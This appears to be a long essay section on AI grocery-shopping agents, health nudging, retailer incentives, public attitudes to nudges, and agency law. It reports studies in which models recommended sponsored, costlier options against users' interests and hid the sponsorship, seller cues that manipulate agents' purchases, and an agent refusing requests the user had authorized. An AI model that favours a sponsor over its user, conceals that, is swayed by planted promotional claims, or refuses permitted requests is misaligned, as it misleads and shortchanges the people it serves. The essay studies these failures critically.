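| Energy | 2,200 kJ | 6 | 2,200 kJ | 6 |
| Saturated fat | 2.6 g | 2 | 2.6 g | 2 |
| Sugar | 0.5 g | 0 | 0.5 g | 0 |
| Sodium | 600 mg | 6 | 400 mg | 4 |
| Fibre | 4 g | −4 | 4 g | −4 |
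| Protein | 6 g | not counted | 6 g | not counted |
| Score | | 10 | | 8 |

Potatoes don't count as vegetables here. The protein would be worth 3 points, but a food with 11 or more penalty points gets no protein points unless it consists almost entirely of fruit, vegetables or nuts. A tiny difference in salt can therefore change the result. With 0.20 grams of salt per bag, the crisps would have 10 penalty points, get the protein points and pass with a score of 3. With 0.21 grams, they would score 7 and fail.

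Both of the shopper's packets of crisps fail, while a typical 400-gram cottage pie would pass with either 2.1 or 1.4 grams of salt. An agent that used only the pass mark would therefore have no reason to make either swap in the notice, although together they remove 0.85 grams of salt. The full score would reflect the difference between the crisps, but it would count a similar improvement in sugar equally, even though she never mentioned sugar.

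Nutri-Score, the A-to-E label that France introduced in 2017, grew out of the Ofcom model, but the two now rate some foods differently. Olive oil gets about 20 points under Ofcom's formula because it is pure fat, but it gets a B under the current version of Nutri-Score, which judges oils largely by the share of their fat that is saturated. Diet cola passes under Ofcom's rules but gets a C from Nutri-Score because it contains sweeteners.

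Food Compass, which researchers at Tufts University published in 2021, rates foods from 1 to 100 on 54 attributes, including vitamins, additives and processing, and compares them per 100 calories instead of per 100 grams. The first version was widely criticized for rating some sweetened, vitamin-fortified breakfast cereals above eggs fried in butter, and its developers later revised it. An agent that used the first version might have replaced a shopper's eggs with cereal, then reversed that choice after the revision.

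The systems rate most foods similarly, and it's obvious without a formula that lentils are healthier than doughnuts. Their ratings differ most for foods that are good in one respect and bad in another, including many of the close substitutes an agent would offer. A retailer that can choose the rating system can pick one that favors its own products.

### When a population score fails a person

These scores rate foods without considering who eats them. Someone with diabetes may need to limit starch as well as sugar, but Ofcom's formula penalises sugar but not starch, so plain white rice passes easily. The same person may keep ordinary cola at home to treat low blood sugar. If an agent swapped it for diet cola, the basket's score would improve, but the person would lose that treatment.

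Unsalted almonds score about −5, far better than any crisps, but they could kill someone with a nut allergy. The request for less salt also carries a risk, because some reduced-salt products replace sodium with potassium, which can be dangerous for people with kidney disease or on certain blood pressure drugs. An agent can handle such cases by excluding unsafe products outright, if it knows about the person's condition.

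The score may harm someone recovering from an eating disorder. Her doctors may want her to eat more energy-dense food, which the formula penalises, and frequent grades and swaps could make her more anxious about eating. In the large American swap trial, even people without such a history reported a little more guilt and worry. The agent should let her switch the feature off without giving a reason, because she may not want to explain it to a supermarket.

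The scores don't include price either. The lower-salt cottage pie cost 20p more, and ten such swaps a week would add £104 to a year's groceries. A family that can't afford this might buy less fruit and have a worse diet overall, even though the products it swapped in score better.

Finally, one basket often feeds several people. In a study of health suggestions based on loyalty-card records, participants said that some of the suggestions concerned other people's food. The crisps may be for the shopper's son. An agent cutting saturated fat would tend to replace whole milk, even though British health advice is to give it to one-year-olds. A household's groceries may also contain a reasonable amount of salt per person while one person eats most of it. The agent would have to ask who each product is for, and this gap in its knowledge is a small part of the knowledge problem that critics of paternalism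 raise.

### What a grocer gains

Grocers have their own interest in what shoppers buy. Walmart, the largest American retailer, has an AI shopping agent called Sparky. *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026) reported the company's statement that using Sparky had led to a 40 per cent increase in basket size. Two months earlier, Business Standard had attributed a slightly smaller increase to AI in its headline, *AI has improved basket size by 35%, says Walmart CTO Suresh Kumar* (2026).

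But the 35 per cent came from comparing customers who used Sparky with customers who didn't, according to *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others*. Those customers chose whether to use it, and people probably turn to an assistant more often for a big weekly shop than for a pint of milk. Suppose weekly shops cost $120 and top-up trips $40. If 40 per cent of orders placed without Sparky were weekly shops, the average order would be $72. If 76 per cent of Sparky orders were weekly shops, the average Sparky order would be $100.80, which is 40 per cent higher, even if Sparky had no effect on what anyone bought.

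The figure doesn't measure health, either, since a larger basket could contain more vegetables or more ice cream. It does show what Walmart measures and is proud of. An agent rewarded for basket size would have little reason to suggest that a shopper skip the crisps, as the browser extension in the Australian salt trial sometimes did. Advertising adds another motive, because food manufacturers can pay for a place in front of shoppers. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time*, described the company's strategic shift toward e-commerce, memberships and advertising.

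Governments can give retailers a competing motive to sell healthier food. In its 2025 ten-year health plan, the British government promised to make large food companies report how healthy their sales are and to set targets for improving them. It left companies free to choose their methods, such as changing recipes, layouts or loyalty offers. A shopping agent that nudged thousands of purchases a day toward healthier food would be an obvious addition to those methods.

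How well such a target would serve the June shopper depends on how the government defined it. If it measured the share of sales that pass Ofcom's test, a grocer would gain nothing from either of her swaps, but would gain from selling her more food that passes. A 10-kilogram basket with 4 kilograms of failing food has a pass rate of 60 per cent. Adding 2 kilograms of potatoes and yoghurt raises that to 67 per cent, even if she buys just as many crisps. A target based on average scores would reward the reduced-salt crisps a little, but the grocer could still improve its average by selling her more bulky, healthy food. Targets therefore give retailers a reason to steer customers toward purchases that improve the sales report rather than toward each customer's own goal.

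### Agents with a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University and the University of Washington tested what language models do when a company's interests conflict with a user's. They had 23 models help people book flights. The company's instructions suggested that each model favour certain airlines, whose tickets earned the company a commission. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a model's bias for or against an airline couldn't explain the result.

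Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, customers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for those who seemed poor. A grocery agent would have years of spending records from which to infer how well off a customer is.

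Asking for a specific product only partly protected customers from sponsored suggestions. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, much as the June shopper asks for her usual crisps. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so in at least 81 per cent of trials in every condition. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, and the models usually gave prices. But when models mentioned a sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time.

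The models were following the company's instructions, so these results mostly show how little a company has to do to make a shopping adviser promote sponsored products. Telling models to serve only the customer improved the behaviour of many, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini's rates of sponsored recommendations often rose above 90 per cent despite that instruction. Newer models may behave differently, and the differences between companies' models suggest that training can have a large effect.

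Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models and found that asking for a comparison, in about 30 tokens (word fragments), removed the effect of sponsorship on all of them. The request didn't help when the sponsored product was itself harmful, such as a predatory loan. Users also have to know they need the defence, and a shopper who says "order the usual" hasn't asked for a comparison.

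### Cues that sellers can buy or write

Sellers can influence an agent without help from the company that runs it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. Three models shopped there for goods such as toothpaste and toilet paper, with instructions to use their best judgement. For each type of product, the researchers created 500 versions of the page, randomly changing positions, prices, ratings and badges. Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure how each one affected what the models bought.

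They estimated a number β for each cue. If a product has probability p of selection without the cue, its probability with the cue is

p × e^β / (1 − p + p × e^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge had a β of 1.06, which raises a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent to 24 per cent. The models were less likely to choose products with a "Sponsored" tag, but advertisers usually also pay for a better position. The last column below adds the effects of the tag and the position for a product that moves from the bottom row to the top.

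| Model | Starting chance | With "Sponsored" tag | With "Overall Pick" badge | Sponsored and moved to top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 8% | 43% | 11% |

So with two of the three models, an advertiser could still gain a lot overall despite the tag. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. The position effect also changed without warning between releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash. An earlier version chose more often from the bottom row, and the next chose more often from the top. A shopper could therefore get different crisps after a software update unrelated to health or her preferences.

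Allouah and colleagues also had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a toilet paper brand's share of Claude's purchases by 15 percentage points.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how AI agents and people choose between two similar products. It tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials but only 30 people, so the human figures are rough. In some trials, the researchers added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product's page. The added line made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose that product, compared with 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 for GPT-5, though a few models hardly reacted. A better customer rating made OpenAI's o4-mini 81 points more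 likely to choose a product, compared with only 5 points for people.

The strongest line claimed that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made the item its top pick. Health claims similarly rely on an expert's authority. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), a study of skincare recommendations, found that three models always recommended well-known brands when the products were otherwise identical. Marketing that appealed to authority, including invented clinical evidence, could overcome that advantage, and had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars in customer ratings. A snack maker might try "recommended by leading cardiologists" on an agent looking for heart-friendly crisps. The agent should rely on the nutrition panel, which the law regulates, and ignore promotional language.

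Instructions from the user can override these cues. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust experts, the added lines lost nearly all their effect. When told that the user valued experts highly, the agents followed the lines almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. They treated the stated preference as decisive, where a person would have weighed it against other considerations. Nobody has yet tested this with groceries, but if agents treat "less salt" the same way, an agent may protect the shopper from advertising and still buy her a packet that costs twice as much and that she dislikes.

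### When sellers change their prices

Even an agent that chooses perfectly can leave its users worse off if sellers respond by charging more. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, November 2026) models this mathematically. In this model, three firms sell products of different quality. A shopping platform lists two of them, while the third is hard to find without AI. A shopper who values quality at θ pounds per point gains θq − p from a product of quality q and price p.

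Without an AI agent, shoppers compare the two listed products and pay too much attention to whichever attribute stands out. In the model this turns out to be price, so they count only a fraction δ of quality's value. An agent searches all three products, counts quality in full and picks the best one for each shopper. Sellers know this when they set their prices.

Suppose three ready meals have qualities of 10, 8 and 5, shoppers' values of θ are spread evenly from £0 to £2, and δ is 0.5. Suppose also that the meals cost nothing to make, which keeps the algebra simple. If the platform lists the two best meals, the model's formulas give these results.

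| | No AI | Agent, if listed prices stayed the same | Agent, after sellers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of best meal | £1.25 | £1.25 | £2.38 |
| Price of middle meal | £0.50 | £0.50 | £0.76 |
| Price of third meal | not listed | £0.24 | £0.24 |
| Average gain per shopper | £8.75 | £8.83 | £7.97 |

When an agent gives quality its full weight, the average shopper gains 8p from better choices but then loses 86p to higher prices. Shoppers who focused on price had been forcing the two sellers to compete fiercely. With the agent choosing, the maker of the best meal can charge more for it without losing many customers.

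The result would reverse if the platform had listed the best and worst meals instead. The agent would then add the middle meal as a competitor, and prices would fall from £2.86 to £2.38 for the best meal and from 71p to 24p for the worst. Every shopper would be at least as well off as before. Whether an agent raises prices therefore depends on what people could easily buy without it.

Something similar could happen to healthier products, although the model isn't about health. If many agents would pay up to 20p more for a lower-salt pie, its maker would have good reason to charge the full 20p extra. Competition from other low-salt pies would limit the increase, as would agents that compared several shops. Tech Times UK's *'We Don't Set Different Prices'* (2026) reported that Walmart's chief executive has promised not to use personal data to set individual prices. That promise would not prevent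 such an increase, because every shopper in the model sees the same price.

### Health steering, or any agent the user doesn't control?

Most of this evidence comes from agents that had no health goal. The sponsored flights, the top-row toothpaste and Walmart's larger baskets would worry a shopper whose agent promised only to do as she asked. Whenever she asks for "crisps" without naming a brand, the agent's choice can serve someone else's interests. The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that a grocer's agent becomes trustworthy once it stops promoting health.

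Health steering does add a problem of its own, because it gives the agent an excuse to choose more profitable products. Suppose two packets of crisps each contain 0.30 grams of salt, a third less than a shopper's usual crisps. One is the same price as her usual crisps, and the other costs 40p more and has a larger profit margin. An agent that puts the dearer packet in her basket can truthfully say that it cut her salt by a third. If its goal is "healthier" food in general, it can also justify its choice by whichever of salt, sugar, fibre or processing favours the most profitable product.

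A narrow health instruction such as "less salt, same kind of food, no more than 20p extra" gives a grocer fewer of those excuses than "a couple of other things for dinner", and the shopper can check all three conditions herself. The case against vague steering by a seller is therefore strong, but it is much weaker when the user picked the measure.

Auditors who place dummy orders could also test for this bias in cases where two lower-salt packets were equally suitable but one was more profitable for the grocer. An impartial agent would pick the more profitable one about half the time. If it did so in 80 per cent of orders, something other than health was deciding the swaps. The test requires data on the grocer's margins, which usually only a regulator could obtain.

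The shopper could instead use an agent from a company that sells no food and so has none of its own to promote. That company might still take commissions from food shops, and a duty of loyalty to the user would have to cover those as well. The agent would probably also run on one of the same few language models, so a badge or a well-written product description could sway it just as easily.

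## What people accept from a steering agent

An agent could steer people who would rather not be steered, even if the company behind it sells no food. In surveys, most people approve of policies that nudge the public toward healthier food, but they may not want software to change their own groceries. In most surveys about AI agents, few people say they would let one buy things without their approval.

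### Surveys of health nudges

*Do Europeans like nudges?* (Reisch and Sunstein, 2016) reports a September 2015 survey of about 7,000 people in six European countries. The survey briefly described 15 hypothetical government policies, without mentioning costs or benefits, and asked people whether they approved of each. An American survey had included 13 of these policies. The table shows the percentage of people who approved of four policies about food.

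| Policy | Italy | UK | France | Germany | Hungary | Denmark | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning labels on very salty food | 83 | 88 | 90 | 73 | 69 | 69 | 73 |
| Healthy food in a prominent place in large grocery shops | 78 | 74 | 85 | 63 | 59 | 48 | 56 |
| No sweets at supermarket checkouts | 54 | 82 | 75 | 69 | 44 | 57 | – |
| Subliminal cinema adverts against smoking and overeating | 54 | 49 | 40 | 42 | 37 | 25 | 41 |

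Labels were more popular than defaults. Across the six European countries, an average of 78 per cent approved of compulsory calorie, salt and traffic-light labels, compared with 55 per cent for six policies that Reisch and Sunstein classed with defaults. But majorities in every country rejected two of those six, which would have added a carbon charge to plane tickets and a charitable donation to tax returns unless people opted out. Approval of the other four averaged about 65 per cent. One of them was placing healthy food prominently, and none would have added food to anyone's basket.

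Reisch and Sunstein conclude that people object to defaults that take their money without explicit consent, even for a good cause. The June shopper might therefore accept reduced-salt crisps at the same price but object to a cottage pie that costs 20p more. They add that people don't seem to mind when the money benefits them later in life, so she might also accept the pie if she cares about her health.

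Approval was lower in Hungary and Denmark. Reisch and Sunstein attribute the Hungarian results to distrust of government, but Danes generally trust theirs. Controversial health measures, such as a Danish tax on saturated fat, may have contributed.

In *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017) asked people in eight more countries about the same policies. Majorities in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Russia and South Africa approved of most of them. Approval was much higher in China and South Korea, while in Japan it was at the lower end, as in Denmark and Hungary. The researchers suggest that some Chinese respondents may have felt pressure to approve, even though the survey was anonymous.

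### Who is nudging, and how openly

All these policies came from governments, so the results may not carry over to a shopping agent. People's trust in whoever is nudging them seems to matter a great deal. In *Trusting nudges?*, Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2019) surveyed about 5,500 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States. They estimated that an otherwise average person with the least trust in public institutions had about a 55 per cent chance of approving when a government encouraged green-energy defaults, compared with almost 95 per cent for someone with the most trust. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted nudges proposed by scientists more than those from a government working group, and tended to judge transparent nudges more ethical than opaque ones.

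Still, many people accept hidden methods when they like the goal. Nearly half the British respondents approved of subliminal adverts against smoking and overeating, as did majorities in Italy, Australia and Brazil. So public opinion might not stop a company from substituting healthier food without telling shoppers, although nobody asked these respondents about changes to their own purchases.

Approval of a nudge may mostly reflect approval of its purpose. UCLA Anderson Review describes experiments by David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers in which people objected much less to nudging in general when the example they were given served a policy they supported. Someone who approves of an agent that lists low-salt crisps first may just favour eating less salt. She might object if a grocer listed its most profitable crisps first.

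People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. According to a study that Sunstein and colleagues cite, people prefer educational nudges to other kinds, such as defaults, when they compare the two directly, but approve of both about equally when they judge them separately. They also become more willing to accept the other kinds after hearing that they are especially effective. A company could probably increase public support for prefilled baskets by choosing its questions carefully.

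### Approving of nudges for other people

People who approve of a nudge may expect it to affect someone else, as Sugden suspected. People also tend to think that others are more easily influenced than they are, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Cornwell and Krantz (2014), in *Public policy for thee, but not for me*, tested whether this tendency affects support for nudges and incentives. Participants supported policies more when the justification referred to people in general than when it referred to "you".

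The five-country survey supports the same conclusion. Smokers were less likely to approve of campaigns against smoking, and people who often ate meat were less likely to approve of meat-free days in public canteens. Sunstein and colleagues conclude that people don't want to be nudged out of something they like doing. They had thought people with harmful habits might be especially keen on help.

If the same is true of crisps, overall approval could hide opposition among the people an agent would affect most. Suppose 70 of 100 shoppers rarely buy salty snacks and 30 often do. If 80 per cent of the light buyers and 40 per cent of the heavy buyers approve of low-salt defaults, overall approval is 68 per cent, even though 60 per cent of the heavy buyers, whose baskets would change most, do not approve.

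A better survey would ask people about nudges aimed at themselves. Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Do people support nudges as a method to change their own behavior?*, asking about measures meant to improve people's own health and wellbeing. Osman, who worked on that study, cites it in *Could supermarket loyalty cards nudge us to make healthier choices?* when she writes that people's reactions depend partly on whether they want to change. So the January shopper would probably welcome low-salt steering, while someone happy with her diet might not.

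### What people would let an AI agent do

Studies of AI assistants suggest that people are fairly comfortable with steering as long as they make the final decision. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, studied how 305 people responded to assistants with different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted "soft paternalism" but consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, even though they didn't always think such actions reduced their autonomy.

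They may have had other reasons to resist, such as fear of mistakes. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that some people are comfortable with an agent that fills their cart, but most of them don't want it to pay. People also doubt that anyone would protect them if a purchase went wrong. Easy refunds could reduce that fear, but they wouldn't settle whether the agent should have changed the order.

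The largest survey on delegated shopping is *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), from Accenture, a consultancy that advises retailers on AI. In January 2026, Accenture asked 25,590 people in 16 countries how much they would let an agent do.

| What the agent would do | People who would allow it |
|---|---|
| Carry out a specific task, such as reordering a product or renewing a subscription | 74% |
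| Choose a product within set limits, then wait for approval before payment | 32% |
| Choose and buy within set limits, without approval | 9% |

People were most open to autonomous purchases of recurring services such as insurance, at 12.5 per cent. The figure was between 7 and 9 per cent for the other four types of purchase, one of which included groceries. Similarly, the research firm Gartner (2026) found that at most 11 per cent of 322 Americans were willing to let AI make purchase decisions.

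Other surveys found much more willingness. In August 2026, ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* reported that 69 per cent of more than 2,000 Americans would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. The word "something" may explain much of the difference, because a person who would let an agent reorder only dishwasher tablets could say yes to that question and no to Accenture's. PYMNTS' *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* reported that 69 per cent were interested in delegating subscription management, grocery shopping and meal planning, but people who are interested in a service won't necessarily let it spend their money.

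None of these surveys asked whether an agent should replace a product the user had ordered with a healthier one. The closest question came from Wright and colleagues, who found that 63 per cent wanted agents to shop for their "idealized self". Only 9 per cent would allow autonomous purchases, so at least 54 per cent wanted this help but not an agent that bought on its own. The question gave healthier choices, staying on budget and "upgrading more intentionally" as examples, so people could have said yes without wanting help to choose healthier products.

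Wright and colleagues also found that people were more than twice as likely to trust agents owned by brands or retailers as those from AI platforms. The main reasons were that these companies knew their customers' preferences, provided good service and had a large selection. None of these reasons shows that a grocer's health advice is impartial, so people may place the most trust in agents with the strongest motive to sell them food.

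What people say about AI may also be a poor guide to how they would behave. In a British survey covered by Retail Times' *AI is rewriting how shoppers choose health and wellness products* (2026), 79 per cent worried that AI was providing incorrect health information, but 68 per cent said AI-generated information had influenced them, so at least 47 per cent must have been both worried and influenced. A shopper who says she would never let an agent choose her food might still stop checking her basket after a few good deliveries.

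### The dispute over Tesco's loyalty card

The reaction to the salt advice that Tesco's chief executive, Ken Murphy, suggested in September 2024 shows how people may respond when a particular company proposes to nudge them. He imagined a message offering a shopper swaps, and LBC's *Tesco 'could use Clubcard data to nudge customers towards healthier choices'* (2024) quotes part of it: "I would recommend you substitute this, this and this". AOL's *UK's biggest supermarket could urge shoppers to replace unhealthy purchases* gives a fuller version, in which the swaps were meant to improve the shopper's heart health.

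Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, objected the same day. "Tesco has no right to make judgements about what's in our baskets", he said in the group's *Tesco CEO wants to urge shoppers to stop buying 'unhealthy' items* (2024). He also called loyalty schemes a form of mass surveillance. JOE quoted angry customers on social media, including one who wrote, "Every little helps until it's interfering". Others said they would shop elsewhere.

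Henry Dimbleby, who led the government's national food strategy, defended the idea. He told the BBC that companies were already using shoppers' data to influence them, often for the worse, and that his work suggested people were "quite up for being helped to be healthier". But he doubted that Tesco could do it alone. Another supermarket had tried something similar in five shops, and although customers bought healthier food, all five shops became less profitable.

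Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist at University College London, supported the idea with conditions. She thought people often didn't know how much salt they were buying. But she wanted the company to explain what technology it was using and why, let people choose which data to share, and take account of their goals, which might be to save money rather than eat better.

Michie's conditions would address part of the privacy complaint, but not the objection that a grocer should not judge its customers' food. An opt-in might not prevent a backlash either. According to AOL, NatWest, a British bank, angered people in 2023 by using their transactions to estimate their carbon footprints and advising them to give up meat, although the bank said customers had opted in.

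Murphy's example also shows how such advice could be wrong. If a basket contained 250 per cent of one person's salt allowance but three adults shared it, each would get only about 83 per cent of their own. Osman, who wrote her article in response to the proposal, points out that loyalty data is incomplete because people buy food from several shops.

The hostile reaction doesn't necessarily conflict with the 88 per cent of British respondents who approved of salt warnings in 2015. A few angry comments aren't a representative sample, and everyone sees the same warning label, whereas Murphy's message would use a record of one customer's purchases to tell her to change.

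Osman and Sarah Jenkins asked 389 people to assess different ways of influencing their grocery shopping. Discounts on healthy food were the most popular, at 44.7 per cent, while automated sustainable choices got 6.5 per cent. People rated technological methods as slightly less ethical than financial incentives or ordinary nudges, though most found all the methods fairly ethical. A grocer trying to help customers eat less salt might therefore meet less resistance by making reduced-salt crisps cheaper.

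### What approval can justify

Reisch and Sunstein compare public approval to a permission slip for officials. The comparison makes some sense for a law on supermarket layouts, which affects every customer, but an agent can have different settings for each user, so a majority doesn't need to decide for everyone.

Suppose 70 of an agent's 100 users approve of low-salt defaults as a general policy, but only 45 want them for their own shopping. If the company treats the 70 per cent as permission to steer everybody, it will change the groceries of 55 people who didn't want that. If it asks each user, it can limit steering to the 45 who want it. A few of them may even dislike the general policy but want help with their own diets.

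Some users will ignore the question, so the agent needs a default setting for them. Survey evidence could help the company choose one, but it should come from what similar people chose for themselves, not from what they thought was good for the public. The default is still a guess about what a user wants, and her silence doesn't mean she consented to it.

Approval also doesn't show that steering works. Sunstein and colleagues warn that a nudge could be popular and still do "little good and considerable harm". People in their surveys had no information about the policies' costs or effectiveness. Someone might approve of health swaps without knowing that they didn't reliably reduce salt in the large American trial.

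Disapproval has similar limits. If nine in ten people found a low-salt agent intrusive, that would be a good reason not to switch it on for everyone, but it wouldn't justify refusing it to a shopper who asked for one.

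## What an instruction authorizes, and how users can set limits in advance

A shopper who asks an agent to help her eat less salt has authorized it to do something, but "help" could mean anything from sending a monthly reminder to replacing half her groceries. The law has long dealt with the same problem for brokers, auctioneers and others who act on someone's behalf, because their instructions also leave out most of the details.

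### What the law allows a human agent to do

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and lawyers. Under the Restatement, an agent may do what the words of the principal (the person giving the instructions) designate or imply, plus whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of Paul, who hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase contract for Paul. But if the seller is Paul's childhood bully and adds a clause requiring arbitration of any claim over the bullying, Adam has no authority to accept that clause.

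If the agent knows what the shopper means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context. "Order the usual" most naturally refers to specific products in the shopper's order history. The agent can fill that order without replacing any of them, so any authority to make replacements has to come from her January request, "Help me eat less salt." That request clearly lets the agent check labels and suggest alternatives. It may also let the agent choose a low-salt soup when she hasn't specified which soup she wants. It probably doesn't cover replacing products she has picked herself, since many people who ask for help want only advice.

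According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must reasonably believe, at the moment it acts, that the principal wants the action. Its authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the shopper had put her old crisps back every week since January, the agent should have concluded that it could no longer swap them. One order for "the usual" in June is much weaker evidence that she no longer agrees to the swap.

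An agent must comply with all lawful instructions. A human agent who thinks an order is unwise can say so, and can resign, but can't stay in the job and quietly do something else. By that standard, a grocery agent may tell the shopper how much salt is in her ready meals, but must buy them if she still wants them.

These rules were written for people. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying them directly to software and treat them as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid. *AI Agents are not ready* is more sceptical, arguing that software can't owe undivided loyalty because its behaviour depends on training, company policies and hidden instructions that the user can't see or change. That is a good reason not to treat the program as a legal agent, but a grocer can still design software that interprets "the usual" as a reasonable human assistant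 would.

### What she would choose, and what would be best for her

Medicine has two standards for choosing on someone else's behalf. When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors usually turn to a relative or another surrogate. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen, given her values and what she has said. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would be best for her, considering factors such as pain and the chance of recovery. The two can conflict. An unconscious Jehovah's Witness would probably have refused a blood transfusion that could save her life, so a surrogate using substituted judgement would refuse it, while one using the best-interests standard would normally accept it.

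American law and medical ethics generally put the patient's own instructions first, then substituted judgement, in which a surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have. Surrogates turn to the patient's best interests when they know too little about what the patient would have wanted.

To apply substituted judgement to the June order, the agent considers what the shopper would say if it reached her at checkout. Her behaviour since January is the best evidence. If she has tried reduced-salt crisps and gone back to her old brand, she would probably tell it to buy the old brand. If she has been choosing low-salt bread and soup on her own, she might be glad of a different cottage pie.

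The best-interests standard would favour the lower-salt pie for a shopper with high blood pressure. The answer is less obvious for a healthy 25-year-old who looks forward to her crisps all week, because enjoyment is one of a person's interests. An agent that ranks food by salt alone isn't applying this standard properly.

Surrogates, who make medical decisions on patients' behalf, often misjudge what the patients would want. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies that compared patients' answers about hypothetical treatments with their surrogates' predictions. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. A shopping agent may predict more accurately, because people buy foods such as crisps every week, whereas a surrogate may have to predict a choice about a treatment the patient has never needed.

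Both standards exist because patients can't answer for themselves. A shopper can, so the agent needs them only when asking her would be more trouble than it is worth, or when she doesn't reply before the order closes. In those cases, the agent should rely first on substituted judgement for "the usual", because it has years of evidence about her. Best interests matter more when she asks for "a couple of other things for dinner" and probably has no view on the soup.

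### Loyalty and the developers' own rules

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, wants AI agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty. Its *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of Bob, who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would put his "stated interests" first, while a disloyal one might recommend whichever model paid its provider the highest commission. *Loyal Agents*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's description of a joint project between Consumer Reports and Stanford University, instead says that agents should act in the consumer's "best interests".

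The two phrases make little difference to Bob, who wants a good dishwasher. But an agent loyal to the June shopper's stated interests would buy the crisps, while one loyal to her best interests might not. Agency law avoids much of this conflict by imposing duties of both loyalty and obedience. Loyalty governs how an agent uses its discretion, such as when it picks a soup, but doesn't entitle it to disregard a lawful order.

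Loyalty also limits what the agent can earn. Under the Restatement, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions unless the principal consents. That consent counts only if the agent has disclosed all the material facts, and it must cover a specific transaction or type of transaction. If these rules applied to a grocer's agent, a snack company couldn't pay it to favour a reduced-salt brand unless the shopper knew and agreed.

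AI companies seldom accept duties of loyalty to their users. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no promise of loyalty in any of them. He suggests that companies building agents on these models promise specific duties by contract, and that each user fill in an authorization file with spending limits, exclusions and settings for how much the agent may do alone. He tested this arrangement on GPT-4o mini, by then an old and small model, and a second model judged that the agent behaved correctly in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. Some of the failures were refusals of requests the user had authorized. A grocery agent could make the same mistake by refusing a shopper's request for crisps because of what the shopper said in January.

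The companies that train the models also publish rules for the models' behavior. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users make their own best decisions. It says they should avoid "steering users with an agenda" but try to understand the user's goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback when appropriate. Later versions of the rules also tell agents to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. An agent that pushed low-salt food on someone who had never mentioned salt would seem to have an agenda. Asking the June shopper what she meant in January would count as clarifying a detail.

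Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should act, puts more emphasis on wellbeing. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic, and respect their right to make decisions within their own purview. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean toward their autonomy. Salted crisps are much less dangerous than the activities this rule was written for. Claude should also interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, which is close to the Restatement's test.

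Neither document guarantees how a particular grocery agent will behave. Both companies let businesses customise their models within limits, so most of the details will depend on the grocer's instructions. In the sponsored-flight experiment, models often favoured the company instructing them, to the customer's detriment.

### Users who choose their own steering

Much of the dispute would disappear if shoppers decided for themselves how their agents steer them. In *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* (2022), the philosopher Samuli Reijula and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig proposed that people learn how nudges work and use them on themselves. Someone who wants to eat more fruit, for example, can keep it at eye level and put the biscuits on a high shelf. Reijula and Hertwig argue that self-nudging avoids the usual worries about paternalism and manipulation because the person picks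 both the goal and the method.

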